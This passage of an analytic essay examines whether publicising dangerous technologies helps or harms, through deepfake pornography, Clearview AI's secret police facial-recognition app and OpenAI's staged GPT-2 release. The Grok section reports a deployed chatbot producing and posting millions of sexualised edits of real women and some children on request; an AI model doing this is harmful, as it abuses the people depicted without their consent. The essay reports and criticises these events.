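The software learned from pictures of an actress's face and then placed that face over a performer's in an existing video, matching the expressions. Gizmodo's *The Purge of AI-Assisted Fake Porn Has Begun* reported that this took hundreds of images, which a free program could collect from the web. Actresses were easy targets because so many photographs of them exist, but anyone who posted often on Instagram was nearly as exposed.

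Timothy Anderson, an electrical engineer at Stanford, dates the Reddit forum for deepfake videos to 2 November 2017. Motherboard, the technology site of Vice, reported on the videos in December. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), fans set up the forum only after that report. On either account, the secret lasted weeks, much less time than most of the zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras measured.

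In January 2018 another Reddit user released FakeApp, a free desktop program that did the same job for people with no technical training. The forum had 15,000 members on 25 January, according to The Next Web (2018), and nearly 90,000 when Reddit closed it on 7 February. Stylist's *We should all celebrate the deletion of ‘Deepfake’ celebrity porn videos* cited reports that the app had been downloaded more than 100,000 times, and noted that people were using it on classmates, friends and former partners.

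A sixfold rise in a fortnight is consistent with an attention hazard, but the app and the press coverage arrived together, so the figures can't separate their effects. Most members of such a forum also watch videos rather than make them, so the figures don't show how many people began making them. The app probably did more than the coverage to increase the number of makers. A resentful former boyfriend could get the idea from a newspaper article, but in December he would still have had to get machine-learning code running, while by February he only had to download a program.

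News coverage also pushed the companies to act. Gfycat, which hosted many of the clips, began deleting them after news outlets wrote about them. It had no rule on deepfakes, so it relied on a clause against "objectionable" content. Discord and Pornhub announced bans within hours of learning of the practice, and Twitter suspended an account within hours of a question from Vice. Reddit was the last to act. On the day it banned deepfakes, it also closed older forums where members had for years used Photoshop to paste celebrities' faces onto pornographic photographs. Reddit almost certainly knew about those forums already, which suggests that it acted more out of embarrassment than because it had learned something new.

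The makers moved elsewhere, including to a website set up in 2018 to take their videos. It had 12 million monthly users by late 2023 and closed only in May 2025, when a company it depended on stopped serving it. Annenberg School for Communication's *What Is Deepfake Porn and Why Is It Thriving* cites a 2019 count of 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic, all of those featuring women. Early publicity and quick bans did not stop the growth because, within about two months, people had copied the program to their own computers and nobody could recall it, an example of what Ovadya and Whittlestone call an access ratchet.

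### What the Delhi police understood

On 17 April 2018 BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama appeared to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen revealed that the comedian Jordan Peele was providing the voice. Vox's *Deepfakes and fake media are coming for our memories* (2018) described it as a public service announcement, made with FakeApp, that urged people to be more vigilant about what they trust online. Five days after BuzzFeed published its video, somebody put the face of Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist and critic of her country's government, into a pornographic video.

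The video spread through WhatsApp, Twitter and Facebook within hours, and strangers sent her screenshots of it. She told The World (2019) that she vomited, went to hospital and had palpitations for two days. That same week somebody published her address and telephone number, and men threatened to rape her (Committee to Protect Journalists, *Indian freelancer receives graphic threats following false accusations against her*, 2018).

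Three days before the attack, the publisher of a large Indian newspaper tweeted that deepfakes had appeared in America and might be used in India to discredit women. Ayyub read the tweet at the time, but didn't know what the word meant and read no further. Even if she had, she probably could have done little beyond taking her photographs off the internet, probably too late, or telling her friends to expect something of the kind. After the attack she avoided the subject in interviews, because few Indians had heard of deepfakes and she was afraid of giving men with grudges the idea of using them.

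When Ayyub went to the police in Delhi, officers told her, "So what? It's just a porn video." She explained that the face was hers. On 26 April the police had not yet opened a formal case, and the station's head called the matter a "preliminary inquiry". According to HuffPost India (2020), they opened a case only after her lawyers threatened to file it at another station. In August an inspector complained that one of her screenshots lacked a web address, although she had handed in 90 pages of evidence. The police closed the case in July 2020 because they could not identify the culprits, when 14 of the 18 Twitter accounts she had named were still active.

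Ignorance of face-swapping explains little of this. The officers thought the video was unimportant. They didn't tell Ayyub that such a video was impossible or that she must have made it herself, as British banks had told customers about phantom withdrawals. They also had laws they could use. The case they eventually opened covered sexual harassment, criminal intimidation, violation of privacy and the electronic publication of obscene material, and none of these offences depends on how the video was made. They did lack skill, and one of Ayyub's lawyers left a meeting convinced that they didn't know how to find further evidence. But the skill they needed was tracing abusive accounts, an ordinary task that had nothing to do with AI.

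Lack of will seems the best explanation for the police's reluctance to open a case, and politics may have played a part. Ayyub later said that people in the ruling party had spread the video, although in April 2018 she told the Committee to Protect Journalists that she suspected no particular organisation. The social media companies did little better. Twitter usually told her that the accounts she reported had broken no rules. Facebook later said it had removed the original video, but Ayyub recalled that neither company acted on her complaints.

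Viewers' ignorance of deepfakes did matter. The hair and body in the video were not Ayyub's, but she thought an average viewer would look only at the face and recognise her. Her family and friends never doubted her, but someone who didn't know her and had not heard of deepfakes had no particular reason to doubt the video.

Noelle Martin, an Australian, had met the same indifference before deepfakes existed. In about 2013, when she was 18, she searched for her picture online and found pornography with her face on it, which somebody must have made by older methods. She spent years writing to websites. Anyone who had heard of Photoshop could have understood her complaint, but Fortune (2023) reports that some sites never answered, while others took the pictures down and she soon found them up again.

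### The law from 2018 to 2026

Laws against sharing intimate pictures without consent were often a poor fit for fakes, because the naked body in the picture is not the complainant's. But Henry, Powell and Flynn (2018), in *AI can now create fake porn, making revenge porn even more complicated*, found that South Australia, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory already had offences that expressly covered altered images. Elsewhere in Australia, it was unclear whether general laws on harassment or indecency applied.

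In the United States, Virginia extended its law to fakes in July 2019, and California gave victims a right to sue from the start of 2020. Federal law took much longer. Congress held its first hearing on deepfakes in June 2019, where Representative Adam Schiff warned that a foreign state could fake a video of a candidate taking a bribe. The Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025, after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. It makes knowingly publishing an intimate image of someone without consent a crime, whether the image is real or a realistic fake, punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request.

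Almost seven and a half years passed between Motherboard's report and the creation of the federal crime, and the duty to remove came a year after that. Legislators knew about deepfakes for nearly all of that time, but the publicity had focused their concern on elections, even though almost all the videos were pornography.

Britain made sharing sexual deepfakes an offence in January 2024 and creating them an offence in early 2026. In September, Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, told technology firms they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate deepfakes. A European Union ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026.

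Some rules against deepfakes take effect only after a complaint. When Reddit banned deepfakes, it said it would rely on "first-party reports", as The Week's *Deepfakes* noted, and the Take It Down Act's 48 hours likewise start only when somebody asks. But Henry and her colleagues point out that a victim may first learn of a video when strangers begin to harass her, by which time much of the damage is done. A woman who knows that deepfakes exist still can't know whether somebody has made one of her unless the company or somebody else searches the platform.

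### Harm without deception

A woman whose colleagues pass round a fake sex video of her is harmed even if they all know it is fake, because they have still watched it and she has to sit across from them in meetings. In June 2018 the human rights group WITNESS brought together thirty technologists, researchers and journalists. The resulting report, *Mal-uses of AI-generated Synthetic Media and Deepfakes* (2018), noted that with many malicious deepfakes, a lot of viewers realise the material isn't real. Anne Craanen of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) calls the physical and psychological damage that still follows "embodied harms". ISD's *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026) mentions body dysmorphia and self-censorship among the people affected.

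Viewers who know that a video is fake may not be able to disregard it either. In 2026, Clark and Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, published three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Each participant watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral lapse, and some first read a warning that the video was fake. Most of those warned still let the video influence their judgement of the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. The researchers concede that the wording of the task may explain part of this, because asking whether a person is guilty invites participants to use the only evidence they have. A confession also differs greatly from pornography, where viewers aren't weighing a claim at all.

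This limits the claim that ignorance makes misuse more harmful. In the first section's model, publicity reduces harm by making attempts fail more often, as when the target of a voice-cloning fraud hangs up. But a deepfake made to humiliate someone needs neither the victim's cooperation nor anyone's belief, so it succeeds about as often whether or not people know the technique exists. An announcement that attracts even one more maker therefore increases harm, unless it also leads to laws, bans or restrictions that deter makers.

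The argument applies less well when the maker wants people to be deceived. If viewers know that fakes are common, a woman can say "that isn't me" and expect people to listen. Someone whose real pictures have leaked can also deny them, a case where the liar's dividend benefits a person who deserves it. Ayyub was the target of both a smear and a humiliation, and public awareness of fakes would have helped her against the smear but very little against the humiliation.

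Even if a possible victim knows about the danger, she can take few precautions. The obvious one is to stop posting pictures of herself online, and Ayyub repeatedly asked herself whether she had been wrong to post personal photographs. But for a journalist, or anyone else whose work depends on being seen, having to take that precaution is a large part of the harm.

### Grok and the undressing of photographs

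In the last days of 2025, many users of the social network X discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to put her in a bikini. Grok posted the altered picture publicly in the same thread, where anyone could see the original, the request and the account that had made it. The harm did not depend on deceiving anyone, and the woman often saw the exchange in her own notifications. Nearly anyone could use the feature, and within days it was international news.

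The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the images Grok posted over nine days, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images of adults and children over 11 days. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, used AI to help classify them, counted 12,995 as sexualised and scaled that count up to the full set.

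Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* points out that the CCDH did not look at the original photographs or the requests and did not try to establish consent, so some of the three million images may show people who requested them, or no real person. The estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children corresponds to about 101 images in the sample. If the sample was random, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000, although that number is near the middle of the range. The episode was still large, since even a tenth of the lower estimate would be 180,000 pictures in nine days.

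The Grok case is an unusually clear test of whether knowing about a capability protects people from its misuse. The women in the photographs knew what Grok could do, and often knew who had prompted it, but this hardly protected them.

Publicity did make governments react faster. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January, and by 14 January the Irish police had 200 investigations under way. The Delhi police, by contrast, had opened Ayyub's case only under pressure from her lawyers. It helped that the abuse was public, because researchers could count posts but could not have counted pictures that people made on their own computers. But similar requests had been appearing on X since May 2025 without any comparable response, and the abuse was apparently easy to ignore until somebody published totals.

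Musk's AI company xAI, which built Grok, then began to restrict access. On 9 January it limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers, although everyone could still use the editing button and the separate app. On 14 January it announced that X users could no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothes. These restrictions were only partly effective. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that a day later 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that sexual deepfakes were still there. Even so, only limits on what the tool would do had much chance of reducing the number of new pictures.

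The EU's Digital Services Act already required X, as a very large platform, to assess the risks of its own services every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. She cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and concludes that the safeguards were removed or never built, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. If she is right, this was another failure of will. The European Commission's inquiry had produced no outcome by 3 December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will do much while regulators fail to enforce the existing ones.

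The new laws also have gaps. The Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so many of the bikini pictures probably fall outside it. Deception may also return in a milder form. 404 Media's *Subtlefakes* describes nonconsensual pictures on X with alterations so slight that they are much harder to spot, and viewers of those pictures do need to know what is possible.

### What warnings cost

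If awareness does little for the victims of sexual deepfakes, the case for general warnings depends on other kinds of fake, where the warnings can themselves do harm. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend in 2018. As Citron put it in Stanford CIS's *How Deepfakes Scramble Our Sense of True and False*, once nothing is believable, a wrongdoer can tell people that they can't believe anything. That same year, experts convened by WITNESS worried that "technopocalyptic" talk was damaging trust in genuine video, including footage of human rights abuses.

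Vaccari and Chadwick tested the BuzzFeed film in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020). They showed 2,005 people in the UK one of three versions: a four-second clip of the fake Obama insulting Trump, a 26-second clip, or the whole film, in which Peele appears at the end. They asked whether Obama had really said it. Only about 16% believed he had, and the short clips did not significantly raise that share. But about 36% of those who saw either clip said they didn't know, compared with about 27% of those who saw the whole film. People who were unsure also had less trust in news on social media.

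The study doesn't show that deepfakes destroy trust, though it is often cited as evidence that they do. Uncertainty and distrust were only correlated within the experiment, and people who distrust the news may simply be readier to say that they don't know. The study also had no group that saw no video. More hopefully, people who watched the whole film, which is a warning, were less confused than those who saw only the fake. The film showed exactly how somebody had made the fake, and this seems to have cleared up doubt about that particular video.

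General warnings did worse in two online experiments by Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). Telling American participants about deepfakes did not help them pick out manipulated political videos, and it made them more likely to dismiss real ones as fake. Lewis and colleagues found much the same in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023). They told viewers that at least one of five videos was a deepfake, and only 21.6% picked out the fake alone. The others wrongly flagged at least one genuine video. Without a warning, people who saw the deepfake were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only real videos (32.9% against 34.1%).

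These experiments measure what people say about clips in a survey, not whether politicians benefit from the doubt. *The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, reports five experiments on that question with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal and then read that he had called the story fake news or a deepfake, apologised, or said nothing. Calling the story fake won back support from the politician's opponents as well as his own party, and it worked better than apologising. It worked when participants had read about the scandal, but had little or no effect when they had watched a video of it. The false claims did not lower trust in the media generally.

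That is a setback for the theory, which expected deepfakes to make video easier to deny, because the experiments found no dividend for video. However, the researchers ran them between 2020 and 2022, when few Americans had seen a convincing fake. CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* describes a study in which nearly 1,300 people told real from synthetic media only 51.2% of the time, and the generators have improved a great deal since. It also describes both sides in the war between Israel and Hamas dismissing genuine footage as fake. Repeating the video experiment today might well produce a different result.

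Courts have shown some resistance to claims that recordings might be deepfakes. In 2023 Tesla's lawyers, defending a suit over a fatal crash, suggested that recordings of Musk praising the company's self-driving software might be fake. The judge called the argument deeply troubling, since it would let any famous person disown whatever they had said on tape.

Gabon is the usual example of the harm that doubt about a video can do to a country. President Ali Bongo fell ill in October 2018 and disappeared from view, while his government released very little about his health. He then looked stiff and oddly expressionless in a video of his New Year's address, and political opponents suggested that it was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 soldiers seized the state broadcaster in a coup attempt that failed within hours. Later forensic examinations found no sign that the video had been manipulated, and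 Bongo turned out to have had a stroke, which would explain his appearance.

The soldiers behind the coup said that the address had strengthened their doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. They could have concluded that from a video they took to be genuine, so the deepfake rumour may not have caused the coup, although many accounts blame it. The official silence about his illness also made the rumours much easier to believe. People had heard nothing reliable about their president for over two months, and they were unusually ready to believe that he was dead or that the man on the screen was somebody else.

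In Pennsylvania, the authorities were too quick to see a fake. In March 2021 prosecutors accused a mother of making deepfakes that showed girls in her daughter's cheerleading club naked, drinking and vaping, and the story was reported around the world. The police had judged the vaping video fake just by looking at it, but specialists who watched it doubted that an amateur could have produced it. Within about two months the prosecutors conceded that they could not prove the deepfake allegation, and a jury later convicted the woman of harassment for sending anonymous messages. The typical error had reversed in the three years since the Delhi police failed to take a fake seriously. The Pennsylvania officers had certainly heard of deepfakes, and they alleged one that nobody ever proved existed.

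### Specific advice

Defenders of publicity can reply that bad warnings cause these failures. "Be careful, anything might be fake" gives people a reason to doubt but no way to resolve the doubt. The Scottish voice experiments give this reply some support, because listeners responded to information about what the software could do but not to alarm alone. Even the information, however, did not make them more accurate.

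Advice on how to judge a story has done better. Guess and colleagues (2020) gave nearly 5,000 Americans a short list of tips from Facebook on spotting false news, such as checking the source and looking for other reports. The share who rated false headlines as accurate fell from 32% to 24%. Belief in genuine headlines also fell, but by less, so the tips improved judgement overall. The effect weakened over the following weeks, and headlines are easier to check than videos.

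Studies disagree on whether teaching people what to look for helps them spot deepfakes. Somoray and Miller (2023) gave some of their 454 participants a list of visual clues, but it made no significant difference to how well they sorted real videos from fake ones. Gray and colleagues (2025) tested still photographs of faces and found that five minutes of training on typical mistakes, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth, raised the share of fakes that ordinary participants caught from 31% to 51%. They still missed about half, and newer software will probably make fewer of these mistakes.

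Advice on checking where a video came from should therefore stay useful longer than advice on what to look for in it. People can search for the original clip, ask the person shown, or call back when someone on a phone or video call asks for money, and these checks work however good the forgery is. In 2018, WITNESS proposed a similar approach for institutions, with journalists and human rights workers writing playbooks for particular situations before they arose.

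Useful advice about sexual deepfakes is different again, because detecting the fake is not the issue. A victim needs to know which offence to cite, that an American platform now has 48 hours to comply with a valid removal request, and that she should copy the web address of every post before it disappears. A police officer needs to know how to demand the account records behind that address. In Delhi in August 2018, four months after the complaint, the inspector objected that a screenshot had no link.

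## Clearview AI's quiet sale of facial recognition to police

In 2019, Clearview AI, a small New York company, supplied police officers with an app that it said could identify almost anyone from a photograph, and tried to keep it secret from everyone else. This was much closer to a quiet release than the spread of deepfakes was, because Clearview decided who could use the software and the public knew nothing about it. Most users were police officers, so the likely victims were people whom officers searched for without good reason or mistook for somebody else. The institutions that should have protected them were courts, city councils, regulators and the officers' own chiefs.

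### How the search worked

The British judges Williams, Church and Butler (2025), in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, describe how Clearview's programs crawl the public web and collect images of faces. Software converts each face into a set of measurements that a computer can compare with others. When an officer uploads a picture of a stranger, Clearview's app returns the closest matches with links to their source pages, which may include a Facebook profile with a name on it. Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who exposed the company, said in Fresh Air's *Exposing the secretive company at the forefront of facial recognition technology* that a search on her own face found a photograph in which she was a passer-by in the background, and that she recognised herself by her coat.

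Older police systems searched mugshots or driving licence photos. By January 2020 Clearview had about 3 billion pictures. Searching a bigger collection can identify more people, but it also turns up more strangers who look alike. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software confuses two different people once in ten million comparisons. A search of a million mugshots will usually produce no false matches, while a search of 3 billion pictures will produce about 300. The officer then has to recognise that those matches are wrong.

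Clearview told The New York Times that it found a match up to 75% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure how often the match was right. In marketing emails, the company described its technology as "100% accurate across all demographic groups". BuzzFeed News found in January 2020 that the company's claims to police were either impossible to verify or wrong.

### Who had the app

Clearview at first offered the app to shops, hotels and landlords as well as police, and let potential investors try it. The supermarket owner John Catsimatidis, who had the app, told Hill that he was eating in a restaurant when his daughter came in with a man he didn't know. He had a waiter photograph the couple and used the app to identify the man.

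From the summer of 2019, almost any officer with a government or police email address could sign up for a free trial of Clearview, usually lasting 30 days, without a superior's approval. According to BuzzFeed News, the company told officers to "run wild" and encouraged them to practise on friends and family, hoping they would then persuade their departments to pay. Records obtained by MuckRock, a site that helps people request government documents, show that about 200 agencies were using Clearview in August 2019. Officers were also running searches on behalf of colleagues elsewhere. By January 2020 the company claimed that more than 600 agencies were using it.

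Clearview's release was only loosely restricted. More than 7,000 people at public agencies had used the app by February 2020, and the heads of many of those agencies didn't know.

### The companies that held back

Google and Facebook could have released something similar years earlier. *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (Allyn, 2023) reports that Eric Schmidt of Google said in 2011 that face search was the one technology the company had built and decided to withhold, for fear of what a dictator might do with it. Facebook engineers fixed a smartphone to the brim of a baseball cap, and it called out the name of whoever the wearer looked at. In an extract from her book, published in Marketplace's *Facial recognition startup Clearview AI could change privacy as we know it* (2023), Hill recalls a federal workshop where companies, officials and privacy campaigners agreed only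 that nobody should release an app for identifying strangers.

That agreement did not bind anyone outside it. The photographs were easy to copy and other programmers had posted usable algorithms online, so Clearview mainly needed to be willing to do what the large companies would not, which Hill calls "ethical arbitrage". In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, counterfactual possession was high, meaning that others could get the capability without the large companies releasing it. The companies' restraint delayed its use by some years.

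Hardly anybody used the delay to prepare. Schmidt's remark was public, but a listener could easily take it as reassurance that the danger had passed, and no rule required Facebook to tell anyone about the baseball cap. When Hill described Clearview to experts in 2019, they were shocked and assumed it had made a technical breakthrough. At an internal meeting in 2021, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called wide access to such tools "a debate we need to have with the public", according to IAPP's *Facebook, Google have unreleased biometrics capabilities*.

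### How the secret came out

MuckRock and a transparency group, Open The Government, had asked large police departments for their records on facial recognition. Atlanta's reply included a confidential memo in which Paul Clement, a former US solicitor general working for Clearview, assured officers that using the app as intended was legal. A researcher sent the memo to Hill in the autumn of 2019.

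She found that the office address on Clearview's website led to a building that did not exist, and that its only employee on LinkedIn was probably invented. Some police officers ran her photograph to show her the results. Clearview had set an alert on her face, and it phoned those officers to tell them to stop talking to her. For a while it also blocked her face from producing any results. The company could therefore see whom the police were searching for and keep a person out of the results, and no outsider had been able to question whether a private firm should have either power.

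The New York Times published Hill's investigation on 18 January 2020. In February, Clearview's chief executive, Ton-That, said on television that the app was "strictly for law enforcement". Late that month, Clearview confirmed to Fortune (2020) that hackers had stolen its client list. BuzzFeed News obtained documents listing 2,228 organisations in 27 countries that had together run nearly 500,000 searches. More than 200 were companies, including Macy's, a department store chain, which had run over 6,000 searches. New York police officers had run over 11,000, although their department had denied any formal relationship with Clearview.

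In 2021, BuzzFeed News published a second set of data, which covered 1,803 publicly funded American bodies and almost 340,000 searches up to February 2020. Only 337 of the bodies confirmed that employees had tried the app, 210 denied it, and most did not reply. The denials are less reliable because 69 bodies denied it at first and then found that they were mistaken. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers couldn't sign up for something like that on their own, then checked and learned that several had. By then the app had been famous for months, but its use was still secret.

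### What nobody could contest

People objected to police facial recognition when they had the chance. San Francisco, Oakland and several other cities had banned it before Hill's article appeared. In Alameda, California, an officer warned Clearview in August 2019 that a paid contract would face "an uphill battle". The city banned the technology that December, but BuzzFeed News found that officers kept using Clearview. A council can't easily enforce a ban if it doesn't know that its officers have free accounts.

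Since 2008 Illinois had let people sue companies that collected measurements of their faces without consent, but people could not use that law against a company they had never heard of. According to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*, the litigation began on 22 January 2020, four days after the article. Clearview's product and the Illinois statute were the same on both dates, and only awareness had changed. This is the clearest evidence in the episode that secrecy itself did harm. Until that January, the only legal opinion on the app that police had seen came from the company's own lawyer.

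The harm to criminal defendants is harder to measure. Randal Reid, a Black man from the Atlanta area, was driving to his mother's house the day after Thanksgiving in 2022 when police stopped and arrested him for thefts in Louisiana, where he had never been. Thieves had bought designer handbags there with a stolen credit card, and Clearview had matched a still from a surveillance camera to Reid's face. He spent about a week in jail. A detective told Reid's New Orleans lawyer about the facial recognition only after the lawyer had asked a shop for the footage and seen that the suspect looked a lot like Reid. Reid sent the police photographs and a video of himself, and prosecutors dropped the charges.

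Clearview's capability was well known by 2022, but the police withheld the fact that they had used the app on Reid. General publicity did not reveal that use, though it may have helped a little, since a lawyer who has heard of face search knows what to ask. A defendant who doesn't know about a match can't find out how poor the original photograph was or how many other people the software suggested.

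Police can withhold a facial recognition match from a defendant even when the system that produced it was never secret. In 2015 officers in Jacksonville, Florida, searched FACES, a police database unrelated to Clearview, and identified Willie Lynch as the man who had sold them $50 of crack cocaine. His lawyers learned of the search shortly before trial and never saw the other candidates it returned, and in 2018 an appeals court upheld his conviction. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in the case of Francisco Arteaga, whom New York police had identified with their own facial recognition system. It ordered prosecutors to hand over details of how the system worked.

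CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years, across all systems. Hill said in 2023 that everyone then known to have been wrongfully arrested this way was Black. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because innocent people who plead guilty without hearing about the match aren't counted. No one knows how many of the searches before January 2020 led police to the wrong person.

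### The defence of secrecy

Clearview compares itself to a search engine that finds only public information, and police say, with good examples, that it solves serious crimes. In one case, an agent at the Department of Homeland Security had a picture of a man abusing a child but little idea where in the United States it came from. Clearview found the man in the background of a stranger's Instagram photograph, behind a counter at a bodybuilding convention in Las Vegas. The photograph led the agent to a workout supplement company and then to an arrest.

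The argument for secrecy is that criminals avoid techniques they know about. The US Marshals Service would not confirm to BuzzFeed News that it used any "specific, sensitive equipment and techniques". This argument makes sense for wiretaps, but facial recognition is harder to avoid. The man in Las Vegas could hardly have kept himself out of other people's photographs, and the app still found Hill when she covered her mouth and nose. Clearview also remained useful to police after the exposé. A year later, they used it to identify people who stormed the Capitol on 6 January 2021, many of whom had filmed themselves without masks.

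Clearview AI has since begun publicizing its work with police. Its press release *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) advertises an operation that found 34 missing children and teenagers. A press release can't show how many of them the police would have found anyway, but publishing one is hard to reconcile with the idea that the work depended on keeping the app secret. Detectives may still need to keep a search secret while a suspect is at large, but that reason no longer applies once they arrest him.

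Some officers also say that a match is only a lead. A police captain in Senoia, Georgia, told BuzzFeed News that he never sought an arrest warrant on a match alone. Defendants would have less to fear from an undisclosed search if every department worked that way. But the captain had received no training in the software, and nobody outside his department could have checked whether he followed this practice.

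### What exposure changed

Facebook, Google, Twitter and LinkedIn demanded that Clearview stop copying pictures from their sites. By the autumn of 2023 none of them had sued, and as far as Hill knew, Clearview had deleted nothing. Its collection had grown to 30 billion images by then, and Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* now puts it at more than 70 billion.

Limits on who could use the app worked better. New Jersey banned its police from using it in January 2020, and Los Angeles banned commercial facial recognition that November, after reporters asked about some 475 searches. Clearview began requiring a superior's approval for trials, and later a case number for each search. In 2022, to settle a suit by the American Civil Liberties Union, it agreed to keep private businesses and individuals out of its database. That shut out the 200 or more companies on the leaked list, as well as people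 who wanted to use the app for personal searches.

Compensation has been slow. *Take It at Face Value* describes how Clearview had too little money to pay everyone in its pictures, so in June 2024 lawyers for the public agreed to settle for a 23% stake in the company. The victims would have profited from Clearview's success. On 13 July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the settlement. Hamilton (2026), writing for the court, found nothing inherently wrong with payment in shares, but objected that residents of a few states stood to receive far more than everyone else. *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026) explains that the nationwide group had no representative of its own.

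Foreign regulators have had trouble enforcing their rules against Clearview, an American company. Britain's data protection regulator fined it £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that decision in October 2025, holding that work for foreign police did not put Clearview beyond British law (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025). Clearview appealed again. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports a three-day hearing that began on 19 October 2026, nearly four and a half years after the fine. *US surveillance and facial recognition firm Clearview AI wins GDPR appeal* (Newsio, 2023) also lists fines in France, Italy and Greece, and reports that Clearview refused to pay the $20 million French fine. Sweden fined its own police, who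 were within its jurisdiction, for using the app.

### Customers and imitators

Clearview's growth figures don't confirm the belief that publicity was also good for its business, though they are too rough to prove that exposure slowed its growth. The company claimed 600 police agencies in January 2020 and more than 2,400 by May, according to Biometric Update's *Central position in biometrics and privacy debate "an honor"*. Much of this apparent fourfold rise after the scandal probably came from counting differently, because leaked data show that people at 1,803 public bodies had already used the app by February. The company's next figure, 3,100 agencies in March 2021, was about 70% higher than the leaked count from 13 months earlier. By its own numbers, Clearview had tripled in the five months before the exposé, when it was still a secret.

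The evidence on imitators is also weak. Hill cites PimEyes, a website that lets anyone search for a face, as proof that others can do what Clearview did. However, two Polish programmers started PimEyes in 2017, years before most people had heard of Clearview, so it is a better example of independent discovery than of imitation. PimEyes is also open to stalkers, which Clearview no longer is.

Clearview's dealings with government are still easy to miss. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs had the app running months before it published a notice that it intended to buy six accounts.

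## OpenAI's announcement and withholding of GPT-2

In 2019, while Clearview was hiding its app, OpenAI publicized what its new system, GPT-2, could do but withheld the system itself. GPT-2 was a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it had been trained on eight million web pages. Given an opening sentence, it would continue in the same style, sometimes for a page. Its best-known sample was a report of the discovery of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

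OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam. OpenAI therefore held back the full model, its training data and its training code. AI laboratories usually published these, and one critic believed none had ever refused to on safety grounds. The announcement doesn't contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which press coverage attached to GPT-2. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and admitted it wasn't sure the decision was right.

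### From February to November

OpenAI did publish the smallest of the model's four versions, along with a paper on its method. The versions differ in their number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and larger versions generally write more coherently.

| 2019 | Parameters in the version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper and samples from the full model |
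| May | 355 million | A large collection of text written by all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it began to speak of "staged release", which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its position. OpenAI's own account, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), simplifies this history by presenting staged release as the choice OpenAI made in February.

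OpenAI announced GPT-2 and restricted access to the full model, but it also disclosed most of the method, so this is not a pure example of an announced restricted release. Rowan Zellers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, complained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that journalists were shown the full model while researchers working on defences at first got a weaker one.

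### The quarrel over withholding

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop the techniques behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for some time. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that people seldom take this kind of threat seriously until they see it. He compared a laboratory releasing such a tool to everyone without warning to a zero-day attack, because nobody would be ready. He argued that by demonstrating the model but withholding it, OpenAI had given everyone at least a couple of months before somebody copied it.

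Howard also saw a drawback to withholding the model. He estimated that reproducing it would take about $50,000 of rented computing, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A government trying to swing a foreign election could easily pay that, but a small group trying to spot its propaganda could not. For people without the money, he wrote, a withheld tool stays "abstract and mysterious": they know it exists but not what it can and can't do. He concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model. In May, a programmer named Adam King partly eased the access problem by putting up a website where anyone could try the versions already released.

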